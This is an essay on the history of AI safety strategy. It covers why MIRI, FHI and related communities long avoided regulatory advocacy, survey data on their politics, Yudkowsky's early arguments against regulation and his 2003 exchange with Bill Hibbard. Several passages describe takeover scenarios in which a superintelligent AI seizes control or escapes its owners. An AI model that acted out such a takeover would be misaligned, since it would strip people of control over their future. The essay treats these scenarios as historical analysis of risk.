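# How early views on regulation shaped the AI safety community's strategy

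## Who were the early AI safety community, and what could they have done?

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It dates from about 2000, when a few writers and researchers began to warn that an AI much more capable than humans could kill everyone or take permanent control of the future. Over the next two decades it grew into a field with its own institutes, donors and close ties to the largest AI companies. Its members put most of their effort into technical research on making AI systems safe, cooperation with the companies building AI, and policy research on what governments or companies should do. Few of them did advocacy, meaning lobbying, campaigning or electioneering for particular laws or decisions. Many also doubted that governments could help.

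The oldest organisation in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since reversed its priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* listed public communication and policy change as its top priorities. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. One explanation for why this change took more than twenty years is that the founders' early views about government kept them away from politics, but there are at least four others.

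### The people and organisations

The early AI safety community began with the extropians, technology optimists who gathered in the 1990s around the principles of the philosopher Max More and an email list that opened in 1991. They looked forward to much longer lives, molecular machines and copying minds into computers, and many were libertarians. The self-taught AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom were all on the list and later shaped the debate about AI risk.

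Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2013) announced its present name after selling its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation with a confusingly similar name. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalls in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and Bourgon dates the organisation's change of focus to around 2003.

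The institute probably turned to safety more gradually than that. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already described the design features of a "Friendly AI", the early name for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humans as it becomes more capable. People in the field now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI to act on the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), finds it unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to create or hasten advanced AI and turned to safety alone.

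Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study what he called existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The institute closed in April 2024. In an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) traces FHI's turn towards AI to a book chapter that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to a general audience.

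In November 2006 Hanson and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with FHI's involvement. Yudkowsky's posts there grew into LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. The network around the two sites is called the Rationalist community. Its members want to reason better, and they worried about AI from the start.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. It took shape in Oxford around Toby Ord, a researcher at FHI, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its early work dealt largely with health in poor countries, but the movement and FHI readily exchanged ideas about existential risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker close to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became the field's largest funder.

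Three companies that wanted to build very capable AI also employed people who feared it. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference the following January. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the founding of OpenAI to 2015, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and that of Anthropic to 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start it.

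The early AI safety community was somewhat less unified than the word "community" suggests. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes several overlapping groups that gradually merged into one, held together by web forums, career advice and shared research. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its first few years. With so few people, "strategy" can mean little more than the work a few of them thought worthwhile and could get funded.

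### The options

The idea of regulating AI already existed in the field. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals then in circulation and sorted them into action by society, outside constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AI safe from within. The proposals for society ranged from doing nothing to an outright ban. Someone deciding how to spend a career or a donation had roughly six main options.

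The boldest option was to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. This was MIRI's plan in its early years, when its tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The plan's appeal was that it didn't require persuading anyone else. But it did require a small charity to beat every government and company to it, and to get the design right.

Technical research does not have to meet the first of those requirements. Researchers work out how to make an AI safe, but other people build it, and they must learn of the results and choose to use them. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner would make decisions. A better understanding of intelligence may also help people build it sooner, and MIRI was worried enough about this to make non-disclosure its default policy in 2018.

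A third option was to persuade AI developers, whether by working at an AI company, advising its founders, or changing what AI researchers considered responsible. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark in this effort. A second conference, at Asilomar in California two years later, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Such persuasion is quick and takes few resources, but the principles do not bind those who sign them, and a company that fully agrees with them may still have competitors that do not.

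Policy research tries to inform rules without campaigning for any particular one. The main early example is FHI's Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017. FHI researchers had already modelled a race between AI projects and found that a winner-takes-all prize pushes competitors to hurry and take less care. Researchers there also proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would share extreme profits from AI with humanity. The line between research and advocacy is not always clear. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015, and several FHI researchers gave presentations to the British parliament, though informing legislators is still different from organising votes for a bill.

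Advocacy in the strict sense means choosing a measure and trying to get it adopted. It takes lobbyists, allies, patience and usually a willingness to compromise, and it can fail completely after years of work. US tax law also restricts how much advocacy a charity may do. Bourgon says this limits MIRI's own political work, and that MIRI cooperates with organisations that are freer to campaign.

The last option was to slow AI down or stop it. The strongest version was relinquishment, which means not developing a technology at all. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for it in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, before MIRI existed, and robotics was among the technologies he wanted to give up. Weaker versions include a fixed-length pause, a cap on the computing power used for a single system, and what MIRI now calls an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development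 later if governments decide they must.

These courses differ in how many people must cooperate, and Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, classified strategies on that basis. Local strategies need only a small group with enough talent and money. Majoritarian strategies need most people, or most of those with political influence. Unanimous strategies need everyone, and one holdout is enough to make them fail. Building a Friendly AI is local, a national law is majoritarian, and worldwide relinquishment is close to unanimous. Anyone could have combined several of these strategies, but an institute with half a dozen staff has to leave most things undone, and for two decades advocacy was usually left undone.

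### Five possible causes

In the early AI safety community, doubts about government went together with a lack of lobbying. The doubts may have caused the lack of lobbying, but the influence could also have run the other way, since people with no access to politicians may come to believe that politicians are useless. Or both could have come from a shared background, such as years spent among programmers who had watched software change the world without government help. The doubts were a cause only if the same people, with the same fears about AI, the same friends and the same donors, would have behaved differently had they held an average voter's opinion of what governments can do.

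If distrust of the state was decisive, the early writers already believed, before considering AI in particular, that governments regulate new technology badly. We would then expect three things. First, people who shared the fear of AI but not the politics should have chosen differently, and early on. Second, the objections to regulation should have been general enough to apply almost unchanged to biotechnology or nuclear power. Third, the distrust should have outlasted the arrival of sympathetic politicians, so those who held it most strongly should have stayed out of politics after 2022 or entered it asking for the lightest rules they could find. FHI offers a partial check on the first expectation. Its original sponsor, Oxford's James Martin School, encouraged its institutes to seek influence on policy, so FHI worked in a setting friendlier to government than the extropian list. But FHI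 also had different contacts and funding, which makes the comparison less clear.

Belief in a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for institutions to react, could also have led to the same behaviour. As Burden and colleagues recount, Yudkowsky's default scenario in the early 2000s gave the first self-improving AI "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Anyone who believes this will care about the design of that one system and not much about a regulator who might notice a problem a year later. If this belief explains the behaviour, strategy should follow people's views on speed rather than their politics, and those who expected slow, visible progress should have shown more interest in institutions. Hanson is a useful case because he came out of the same extropian circle as Yudkowsky but rejected the hard takeoff. The two should have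 disagreed about regulation if views on takeoff speed shaped strategy, and agreed if politics did. This isn't a clean test, though, because Hanson was also less worried about AI to begin with.

Another possible explanation is that there was no political opening. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, hardly any politician thought about human extinction from AI, and even academics tended to dismiss the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most of them regarded it as "very fringe". Bourgon's account fits this explanation. He writes that the difficulty of getting and enforcing an international agreement was so obvious that MIRI put more hope in a technical solution, and that the public and policymakers reacted better in 2023 than it had expected. If lack of opportunity was the cause, we would expect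 the early writings to describe good regulation as unattainable rather than undesirable. We would also expect members to have moved into politics soon after the opening came, without first changing their general views about the state. However, people who push for years before anyone listens help to create political openings, so a group that waits for one may be making it less likely. The rush into politics after 2022 is also not decisive evidence by itself, because much else changed in the same months, including how close dangerous AI seemed to be.

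The early members' skills and contacts may also explain their strategy. They were mostly programmers, mathematicians and philosophers, their acquaintances worked in technology, and people tend to choose problems that suit their abilities. If this explanation is right, training should predict what each person did. Mathematicians would prove theorems, philosophers and political scientists would write policy papers, and anyone with a legal or political background would turn to the law. The judge Richard Posner would be a useful outsider to check, because he discussed the dangers of advanced AI in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, apparently without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The mix of activities should also have shifted as people with other backgrounds joined, even if nobody's opinions changed. When MIRI turned to policy, one reader asked whether staff recruited largely for technical knowledge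 could make the change, and a dissenting colleague argued in a note to the announcement that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Evidence about skills is hard to interpret, though, because an organisation that has already decided on research will hire researchers.

The remaining possible explanation is that funders' preferences set the strategy. The main early donors were Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Thiel's giving to the field seems to have ended in 2015, just before Open Philanthropy's began in earnest. If funders set the strategy, the balance between research and advocacy should have shifted when the main funders changed. Work that donors disliked should have stayed small even where members wanted more of it, and people with independent means or a university salary should have pursued a wider range of work.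 Funding could certainly influence what an organization worked on. Sandberg quotes a complaint that a shortage of private donations forced FHI to seek academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. But donors also choose recipients who already agree with them, and some of these donors had formed their views by reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so a grant that matched the recipient's existing plans may reflect only shared views.

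## What political views did people in these communities hold?

Most extropians were libertarians, who want the state to do very little or to disappear. Libertarians were also common among LessWrong readers, though never a majority in the surveys, while most effective altruists placed themselves left of centre. So the extropians, who first argued about AI risk, were much more hostile to the state than the effective altruism movement, which later supplied most of the money for work on it.

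### The extropians

Max More and a fellow graduate student who wrote as T.O. Morrow founded the journal *Extropy* in 1988, and from the first issue they listed libertarian politics among its topics. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) describes a 1991 issue with essays on privately produced law and on "Order Without Orderers". More also made "spontaneous order", the idea that free markets create order by themselves, one of the extropian movement's five principles. Hughes traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. Hughes (2006) writes that before the extropians, people had associated transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, with the political left.

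The extropian mailing list attracted thousands of subscribers in its first decade. In a poll of the list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". According to the notes to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, another version of Hughes's paper, 18% were liberal or left in the American sense, 5% conservative or moderate, 7% apolitical and 15% something else. More than 80% of the respondents were male and more than half were under 30.

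List members occasionally discussed whether new technologies could cause a catastrophe, but Hughes reports that they generally dismissed the danger as easy to fix or worth the rewards. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to disagree with most of the list about this, whatever they thought of its politics. Many members also expected a "Singularity", a sudden break in history caused by AI or another technology, and their average guess for its date was 2017. Hughes thought the idea appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. If he was right, it will be hard to separate the effects of belief in a hard takeoff and distrust of the state on the AI safety community's strategy, because the same people were drawn to both.

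The extropians distrusted the state but did not avoid politics entirely. In 2001 the artist Natasha Vita-More, who was married to Max More, announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against opponents such as Bill Joy and Greenpeace. Hughes saw no sign that the coalition was more than a press release. But the plan suggests that libertarians were willing to organise politically when they thought a technology needed protection from the state.

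Views within the movement also varied. More replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in 2000 and wrote that extropian ideas were compatible with several kinds of liberal society, though his recommended reading on economics still leaned heavily towards free markets. Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 as a broader group. Its founding declaration warned against "unnecessary prohibitions", but said it would be tragic if advanced technology led to the extinction of intelligent life. The accompanying FAQ, with Bostrom as lead author, suggested taxes and free public services as a remedy if new technologies made inequality unacceptable, and expressed hope that the rule of law would expand to the international level. Bostrom was therefore publicly open to a substantial role for government years before he founded FHI.

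Hughes took a side in the politics he described. He wanted transhumanists to accept state regulation, and some extropians suspected him of trying to pull Bostrom's association, where he became secretary, to the left. However, he corrected some factual errors that More and Vita-More had pointed out, then invited the list to comment on his essay in January 2002. The poll figures also come from the list members' own answers.

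### LessWrong readers

The first LessWrong survey, reported in *Survey Results* in 2009, had 166 respondents, of whom 138 gave a usable political answer. Some of the others sent in manifestos instead of choosing a label. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists ten surveys of the site up to 2023. The political answers from seven of them are shown below.

| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic |
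|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45.0% | 38.4% | 12.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 26.7% | 35.5% | 30.7% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 16.4% + 6.7% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% + 6.3% |

For 2022 and 2023, the last column lists social democrats first and socialists second, because by then the survey offered both labels. Conservatives never exceeded 4.5%.

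Some of the change in these figures comes from the surveys' wording. Up to 2013, respondents chose from liberal, libertarian, socialist, conservative and communist. The organisers then renamed "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" without changing its description, and *2014 Survey Results* estimates that this shifted about eight points away from the liberal label. The renaming can't explain the earlier fall in the libertarian share, but definitions may have affected that too. One self-described libertarian socialist said he chose "socialism" in 2011 only because the examples used "libertarian" in its capitalist sense. The higher libertarian share in *2022 Survey Results* represents only 56 people.

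The labels are also a poor guide to people's views on particular policies. In 2014, survey respondents rated whether taxes should be lower or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average answer was 3.14, slightly on the side of higher. The average for the minimum wage was 3.21, and support for a basic income averaged 3.94. When respondents could describe their politics in more detail, 12.8% called themselves left-libertarian and 10.9% plain libertarian. A typical LessWrong reader in 2014 apparently did not want to shrink the state in every area.

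These surveys covered whoever saw them and chose to answer, so they are a poor guide to the political views of the AI safety community. Responses to the 2023 survey rose after Screwtape advertised it in each of several places, so the choice of where to advertise may have affected the results. About half of the 2012 respondents read the site but had never written anything on it. In *2011 Survey Results*, just 16.5% picked hostile AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic. At least three quarters of those who answered the donation question in 2013 had given nothing that year to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality, a related training organisation. The first survey also took place nine years after MIRI was founded. The figures are good evidence against the claim that nearly everyone in the Rationalist community was libertarian, but they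 don't show how many of MIRI's staff or donors were.

The surveys contain some evidence for the other possible causes. Of the 114 respondents in 2009 who had an opinion about the Singularity, 74.6% preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's, so this view was considerably more common than any political label. Skills were also unevenly distributed. The 2011 respondents included 366 computer scientists but only 15 people in law, and 41 worked for a government.

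### Effective altruists

Effective altruists were much further to the left. In their 2022 survey, 36.8% called themselves "left" and 39.8% "centre left". In another round of the survey, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarian. "Left" can mean different things in Sweden and the United States, but answers did not differ dramatically across most countries with many effective altruists.

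The comparison with LessWrong is rough. The effective altruism survey offered positions from left to right, with "libertarian" as a separate choice, and someone who likes both markets and generous welfare payments might answer the two surveys quite differently. Many effective altruists on the left are also fairly keen on private property and economic freedom. The groups also overlap, with 28% of LessWrong respondents in 2014 identifying as effective altruists.

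Even so, these figures count against the idea that libertarian politics explains the whole strategy. A movement in which libertarians were a small minority also put little of its AI effort into advocacy before 2022. Its members may have adopted this approach from the older Rationalist community without sharing its politics, or something other than politics may have led both groups to it.

### Leaders and members

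None of these surveys looked at leaders separately. The closest evidence is a commenter's analysis of 822 responses to the 2011 LessWrong survey. People with stronger ties to the site were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist, but how long they had been there accounted for almost all of this. Neither their standing on the site nor how much of its core writing they had read made a significant difference. The commenter guessed that Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog, had attracted libertarian readers, and that more people from outside America had joined later.

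The early members were probably more libertarian than later ones, and Yudkowsky's essays do not seem to have converted many readers to libertarianism. Yudkowsky himself was more clearly sympathetic to it. He once defended being "allergic" to people who stress the risks of technology, arguing that in people's minds a few visible deaths from a lack of regulation outweigh the many silent deaths that regulation causes. Peter Thiel, an important early donor to MIRI, is a well-known libertarian. MIRI's leading figures were probably somewhat more suspicious of regulation than the average LessWrong reader was by 2014. Bostrom's public positions were closer to the liberal mainstream.

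### Markets, institutions and political talk

Accounts of this history often conflate belief in free markets, doubt that institutions work well, and reluctance to discuss politics. A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others, and they have different implications for AI.

Belief in free markets is a reason to oppose most regulation, even by a competent government, but not obviously a reason to expect governments to do nothing. In a later online discussion, one effective altruist with broadly libertarian views said he had always expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, though not necessarily well. On that view, people worried about AI should have prepared for regulation from early on, if only to make it less clumsy.

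Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) contains the fullest statement of the doubt about institutions. It discusses when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts and organisations in charge. Yudkowsky gives three reasons why a society may leave an obvious problem unsolved: the decision-makers may gain nothing from solving it, those who know the answer may be unable to convince them, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone. His examples include the Bank of Japan, which he thought had created too little money for years, and American hospitals, which kept giving some infants an intravenous feed that damaged their livers when a better one existed in Europe.

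This is not a specifically libertarian view. Yudkowsky is about as critical of academic science as of government, though he trusts prices in large financial markets. His pessimism gives readers reason to expect less of an AI regulator. But AI companies that each fear falling behind are also in a situation that none of them can improve alone, and a binding law or treaty is a standard remedy for that. The book's argument therefore supports regulation only if governments could agree on a good rule and enforce it. The book came out seventeen years after MIRI's founding, so it is evidence of how Yudkowsky thought but can't have caused the early strategy.

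People usually blame these communities' reluctance to discuss politics on *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky's short 2007 Overcoming Bias post about how to teach and discuss good reasoning. He wrote that people treat political arguments as soldiers and feel they must support every argument on their own side. He therefore advised writers to avoid examples from current politics when their point was about something else.

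In the post, Yudkowsky called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality" and said explicitly that he was not asking people to be apolitical. He said writers could discuss attempts to ban evolution from schools, but should not blame the whole Republican Party for them. Nothing in the post opposes lobbying or new laws.

Readers may still have taken the post further than he intended. It was among the ten that respondents to the 2014 survey most often named as favourites, and some members had long worried that others were treating it as a rule to ignore politics altogether. Most readers apparently did not ignore politics in private, since 59% of the 2014 respondents said they voted. But a norm against political discussion on the site could still have mattered, because people interested in legislation would have found little to do there and existing members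 would have had little practice discussing it.

### Insiders' recollections

Some members later blamed this culture for the lack of policy work. One effective altruist, writing after AI had become a political issue, described the Bay Area Rationalists as technology optimists with a philosophical distrust of government. He thought that a "latent libertarianism" had combined with *Politics is the Mind-Killer* to discourage political engagement, but admitted that this was an overly broad stereotype based on his social experience and intuition. He also blamed the belief in a hard takeoff and the habit of treating AI risk as a purely technical problem. Another member agreed that the Rationalists underrated government competence. A third objected that *Politics is the Mind-Killer* seemed quite measured and asked what influence it was supposed to have had.

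A similar argument broke out in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024). A commenter called Orpheus16 described strong "cultural pressures against policy advocacy". He said he had seen people discouraged from speaking to policymakers, or from disagreeing with a few leading figures, in the name of unity among those who worried about AI. He suggested that if the community had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", everyone would take it for granted that governments should decide what happens with AI, and involving companies would seem reckless.

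Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, had begun the exchange by disagreeing with Tabarrok. He said that supporters of AI regulation knew how often regulation fails, but wanted to try it because they thought the alternative was worse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that they had not thought much about how companies might capture an AI regulator and make the danger worse. He had seen very little written about this, and he also worried that governments could become totalitarian or be worse at alignment than the companies. These are objections to particular AI policies, and a person could hold them without disliking regulation in general.

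Ngo also said that the danger of capture rarely came up in his conversations unless he raised it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who remembered bringing it up with Ngo many times over the previous two years and even calling it the most likely outcome. If two people can remember their own recent conversations so differently, recollections of the community's mood ten or twenty years earlier deserve much less weight than what its members wrote at the time.

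## What were the original arguments against regulating AI?

*Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length paper from 2001, contains the early AI safety community's first detailed case against regulation, which runs a few pages. The sixth chapter considers three policies. Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign in their headings, and gave a plus sign to "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want and trying to speed it up.

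### Regulation

Some of Yudkowsky's objections were about AI itself and would have applied however well governments worked. He thought no court could tell whether a developer had obeyed a law requiring Friendliness. For comparison, he cited nanotechnology guidelines which recommended that any self-replicating machine encrypt its blueprint so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for this encryption fairly easily. But much of a Friendly AI's design would depend on whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their reasons when they taught it, and no inspector could check that. A Friendliness law would be like a law requiring programmers to write "modular" code, made of self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that looked modular but wasn't.

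Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could write a law that a court could enforce and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He was right that regulators would struggle to judge an AI's goals, since developers still cannot do so reliably. But hardly any safety law guarantees safety, and governments can also regulate things that are easier to observe, such as how much computing power a company uses or which tests it has run. His preferred policy did not meet his standard either, because research on Friendly AI might fail.

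He preferred to rely on the researchers. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest people, who were the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness, while a committee would enforce whatever it found most plausible. He conceded that a review board could do some good if there were so many leading projects that the weakest knew less than the board did, but he expected the board to cause trouble for all the others.

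This faith in researchers was probably the weakest part of the case, and Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt it a few pages earlier. He argued that as computers improve, building an AI takes less insight but making it Friendly takes just as much, so eventually people will be able to build an AI without being clever enough to make it safe. Something like this has happened. The leading AI companies did hire many of the best researchers, some of whom worried about safety, but much of their progress came from larger neural networks and more computing power, and nobody understands in detail how the resulting systems work.

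Yudkowsky's other objections were political. Almost every proposal he had heard would have made some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the Laws of Robotics that the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories cannot disobey. He thought such proposals treated an AI as a resentful human in need of restraint. In his theory, a safe AI would want to be Friendly and would need the freedom to correct its programmers' mistakes, but legislators would see that freedom as a loophole. He thought a government could in practice enforce only Asimov-style rules, so he expected whatever Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable".

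Governments have regulated AI without writing Asimov's Laws into statute. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report their largest training runs, in which they build a model from data, and to share the results of safety tests. A government can enforce these requirements without assuming that the AI wants to rebel. Yudkowsky had overlooked this kind of regulation.

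He also warned that politics would stop a young theory from developing. He expected to improve on his own ideas, and he feared that political influence would replace open argument about them. This objection has held up better. AI companies do not use the architecture that *Creating Friendly AI* describes, so a 2001 law requiring it would have been a mistake. But the objection applies only to laws that prescribe a design.

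The last objection was ethical. Yudkowsky wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" does not work well as a social process, and that it breaks down as soon as a second person makes the same demand.

Most of Yudkowsky's political objections would apply to almost any new technology, and the chapter's tone suggests that he disliked regulation before he considered AI. He had come from the extropian list, where most people distrusted the state. He wrote of a human "will to meddle" and complained that technophobia had outweighed hard numbers in much clearer engineering questions. But he did not condemn every rule. He thought inspectors could check the nanotechnology guidelines, and he found it at least vaguely plausible that a public backlash could keep human cloning rare. He also wanted people who understood the problem to put informal pressure on AI projects. He would probably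 have rejected a Friendliness law even if he had trusted Congress, because he did not believe anyone knew how to write one. His distrust of Congress better explains why he never looked for a more modest law.

### Relinquishment and selective support

Bill Joy's *Wired* essay was the best-known argument for relinquishment at the time. Joy feared that self-replicating technologies would let small groups do damage that had once taken an army, and he pointed to biological weapons as a technology that countries had agreed to give up.

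Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". Humanity was not united enough to decide against developing AI, he wrote, and if it were, it could much more easily end world hunger. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might ban AI while computing power kept getting cheaper. AI would then come within reach of the countries that had refused to join the ban, then smaller groups, then "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually someone might create it by accident. He wrote that anyone who claimed they could halt progress in computing should first abolish nuclear weapons as a test, since those have few civilian uses.

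The history of biological weapons partly supports him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, though most other countries seem to have complied. His forecast about computing was also right. But no lone hacker has come close to building the most capable systems, which need data centres costing billions of dollars and chips that only a few factories can make. A halt would therefore need far fewer people to cooperate than he supposed, at least at first. Smaller groups will later be able to repeat what only the largest companies can do now, so his argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause.

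Yudkowsky also thought that people were bad at choosing between risks. In his example, a plan to avoid all danger has a 5% chance of working, and if it fails there is a 90% risk of catastrophe. The alternative carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The first plan's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is more than four times as high. People may still prefer the first plan because it seems to offer a chance of complete safety.

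The arithmetic is correct, but he invented the numbers, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. The plan to avoid all danger would be the safer choice if it had a better than 78% chance of working. Even with a 5% chance, it would be safer if the risk of going ahead were above 85.5%. Someone who loses high hopes for Friendly AI can therefore go from opposing a halt to demanding one without changing their opinion of governments.

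The example also assumes that a failed attempt to stop AI leaves everyone worse off than no attempt. Yudkowsky argued that a ban would prevent academics from sharing work on Friendliness, push AI projects into secrecy and give the lead to groups that cared less about safety. Even a campaign that changed no laws could teach the public to see AIs as enemies, which he thought would make his theory harder to explain. He doubted that the campaigners would notice this harm, because people who are sure they can stop a technology do not plan for its arrival.

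Yudkowsky also thought delay was dangerous because he expected molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to become an extinction risk of its own. He wanted AI to come first because a Friendly AI could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not help make an AI Friendly. This premise has not held up well so far, since such machines still do not exist and AI has advanced rapidly. Without a race between the two technologies, slowing AI down is much less dangerous.

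That left selective support, whose great advantage, Yudkowsky argued, was that it needed no minimum amount of political power. Each additional researcher or donor could speed up Friendly AI slightly, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes. He described this as essentially MIRI's strategy. MIRI had started its own Friendly AI project, urged other projects to take Friendliness seriously and spread its theory as widely as it could.

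The advantage applies to spreading ideas, but it is doubtful for building the AI. If the first powerful AI decides everything, a Friendly AI project that finishes second achieves nothing, so it too must reach a threshold before it does any good.

Governments can also offer selective support. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in his 2010 essay "Accelerating AI" that a ban would be very hard to verify and would favour countries that ignored it. He wanted the US government to fund research on Friendly AI instead. His position is slight evidence against the idea that anyone with legal training would have turned to regulation. The early MIRI does not seem to have pursued his combination of doubts about regulating AI and willingness to use public money.

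### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky soon had to defend his chapter against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who shared his fear of AI but not his view of government. Hibbard had written about superintelligent machines since 2001. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the abbreviation of MIRI's old name) to two mailing lists about advanced AI. It begins with the charge that MIRI had failed to recognise the importance of politics in making AI safe.

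Hibbard thought it naive to rely on researchers' good intentions. The most dangerous AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and the computers' owners would choose the AIs' goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else, through an agency that monitored AI development much as other agencies restrain polluters and the makers of dangerous products.

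In his reply the next day, Yudkowsky said that people had also learned from history not to trust the good intentions and competence of governments. But his main answer was that Hibbard had misunderstood the danger. Few people want to destroy the world, but someone might do it by accident. A company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would lose control of it and die with everyone else instead of getting rich, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also said he could not write rules that would keep a project safe. Any researcher who understood the problem well enough to follow such rules could have written them without his help.

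Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- Their power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI.
- AIs improve gradually and together, with no hard takeoff and no decisive "first" AI.
- Giving an AI whatever morality you like is easy.
- Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
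- Society and the developers want different things from AI, in ways that officials can understand and that matter more than the developers' greater competence.

More than twenty years later, Hibbard's assumptions about computing resources and gradual progress look better than Yudkowsky expected. Several companies have built AIs of roughly similar ability by similar methods, and the AIs have improved step by step, though a sudden jump may still come. But Yudkowsky understood the technical problem better than Hibbard did. He was right that it is hard to give an AI a chosen morality or to judge a design by inspecting it.

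Yudkowsky also conceded that he might treat the whole subject as "ordinary politics" if AIs were not capable of rapid self-improvement and officials could understand the choices that mattered. His opposition to regulation in 2003 depended partly on his belief in a hard takeoff. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought the speed of takeoff was the main disagreement.

Hibbard broadly accepted this on 26 May. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give the public time to become frightened and politicians time to respond. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was technically impossible, and thought Joy himself was pessimistic about one. He also thought regulating AI in 2003 would be counterproductive, when nobody was close to real machine intelligence. The practical disagreement was therefore narrower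 than it first appears. Hibbard wanted people to start building public support for a law they would need later.

He also answered the objection that regulation would hold back responsible projects and let outlaws win. He argued that an illegal project would have to hide its computers and staff, while a government project could draw on vast public resources. He had no such answer for countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would spread and learn to cooperate, or that one of them would build a safe AI first.

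The same day, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every advocate of regulation so far had failed to do this.

Hibbard answered on 29 May, after admitting that he had no experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that could learn and could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, which he guessed should be about 10¹⁵. The machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness, which experts would train it to recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

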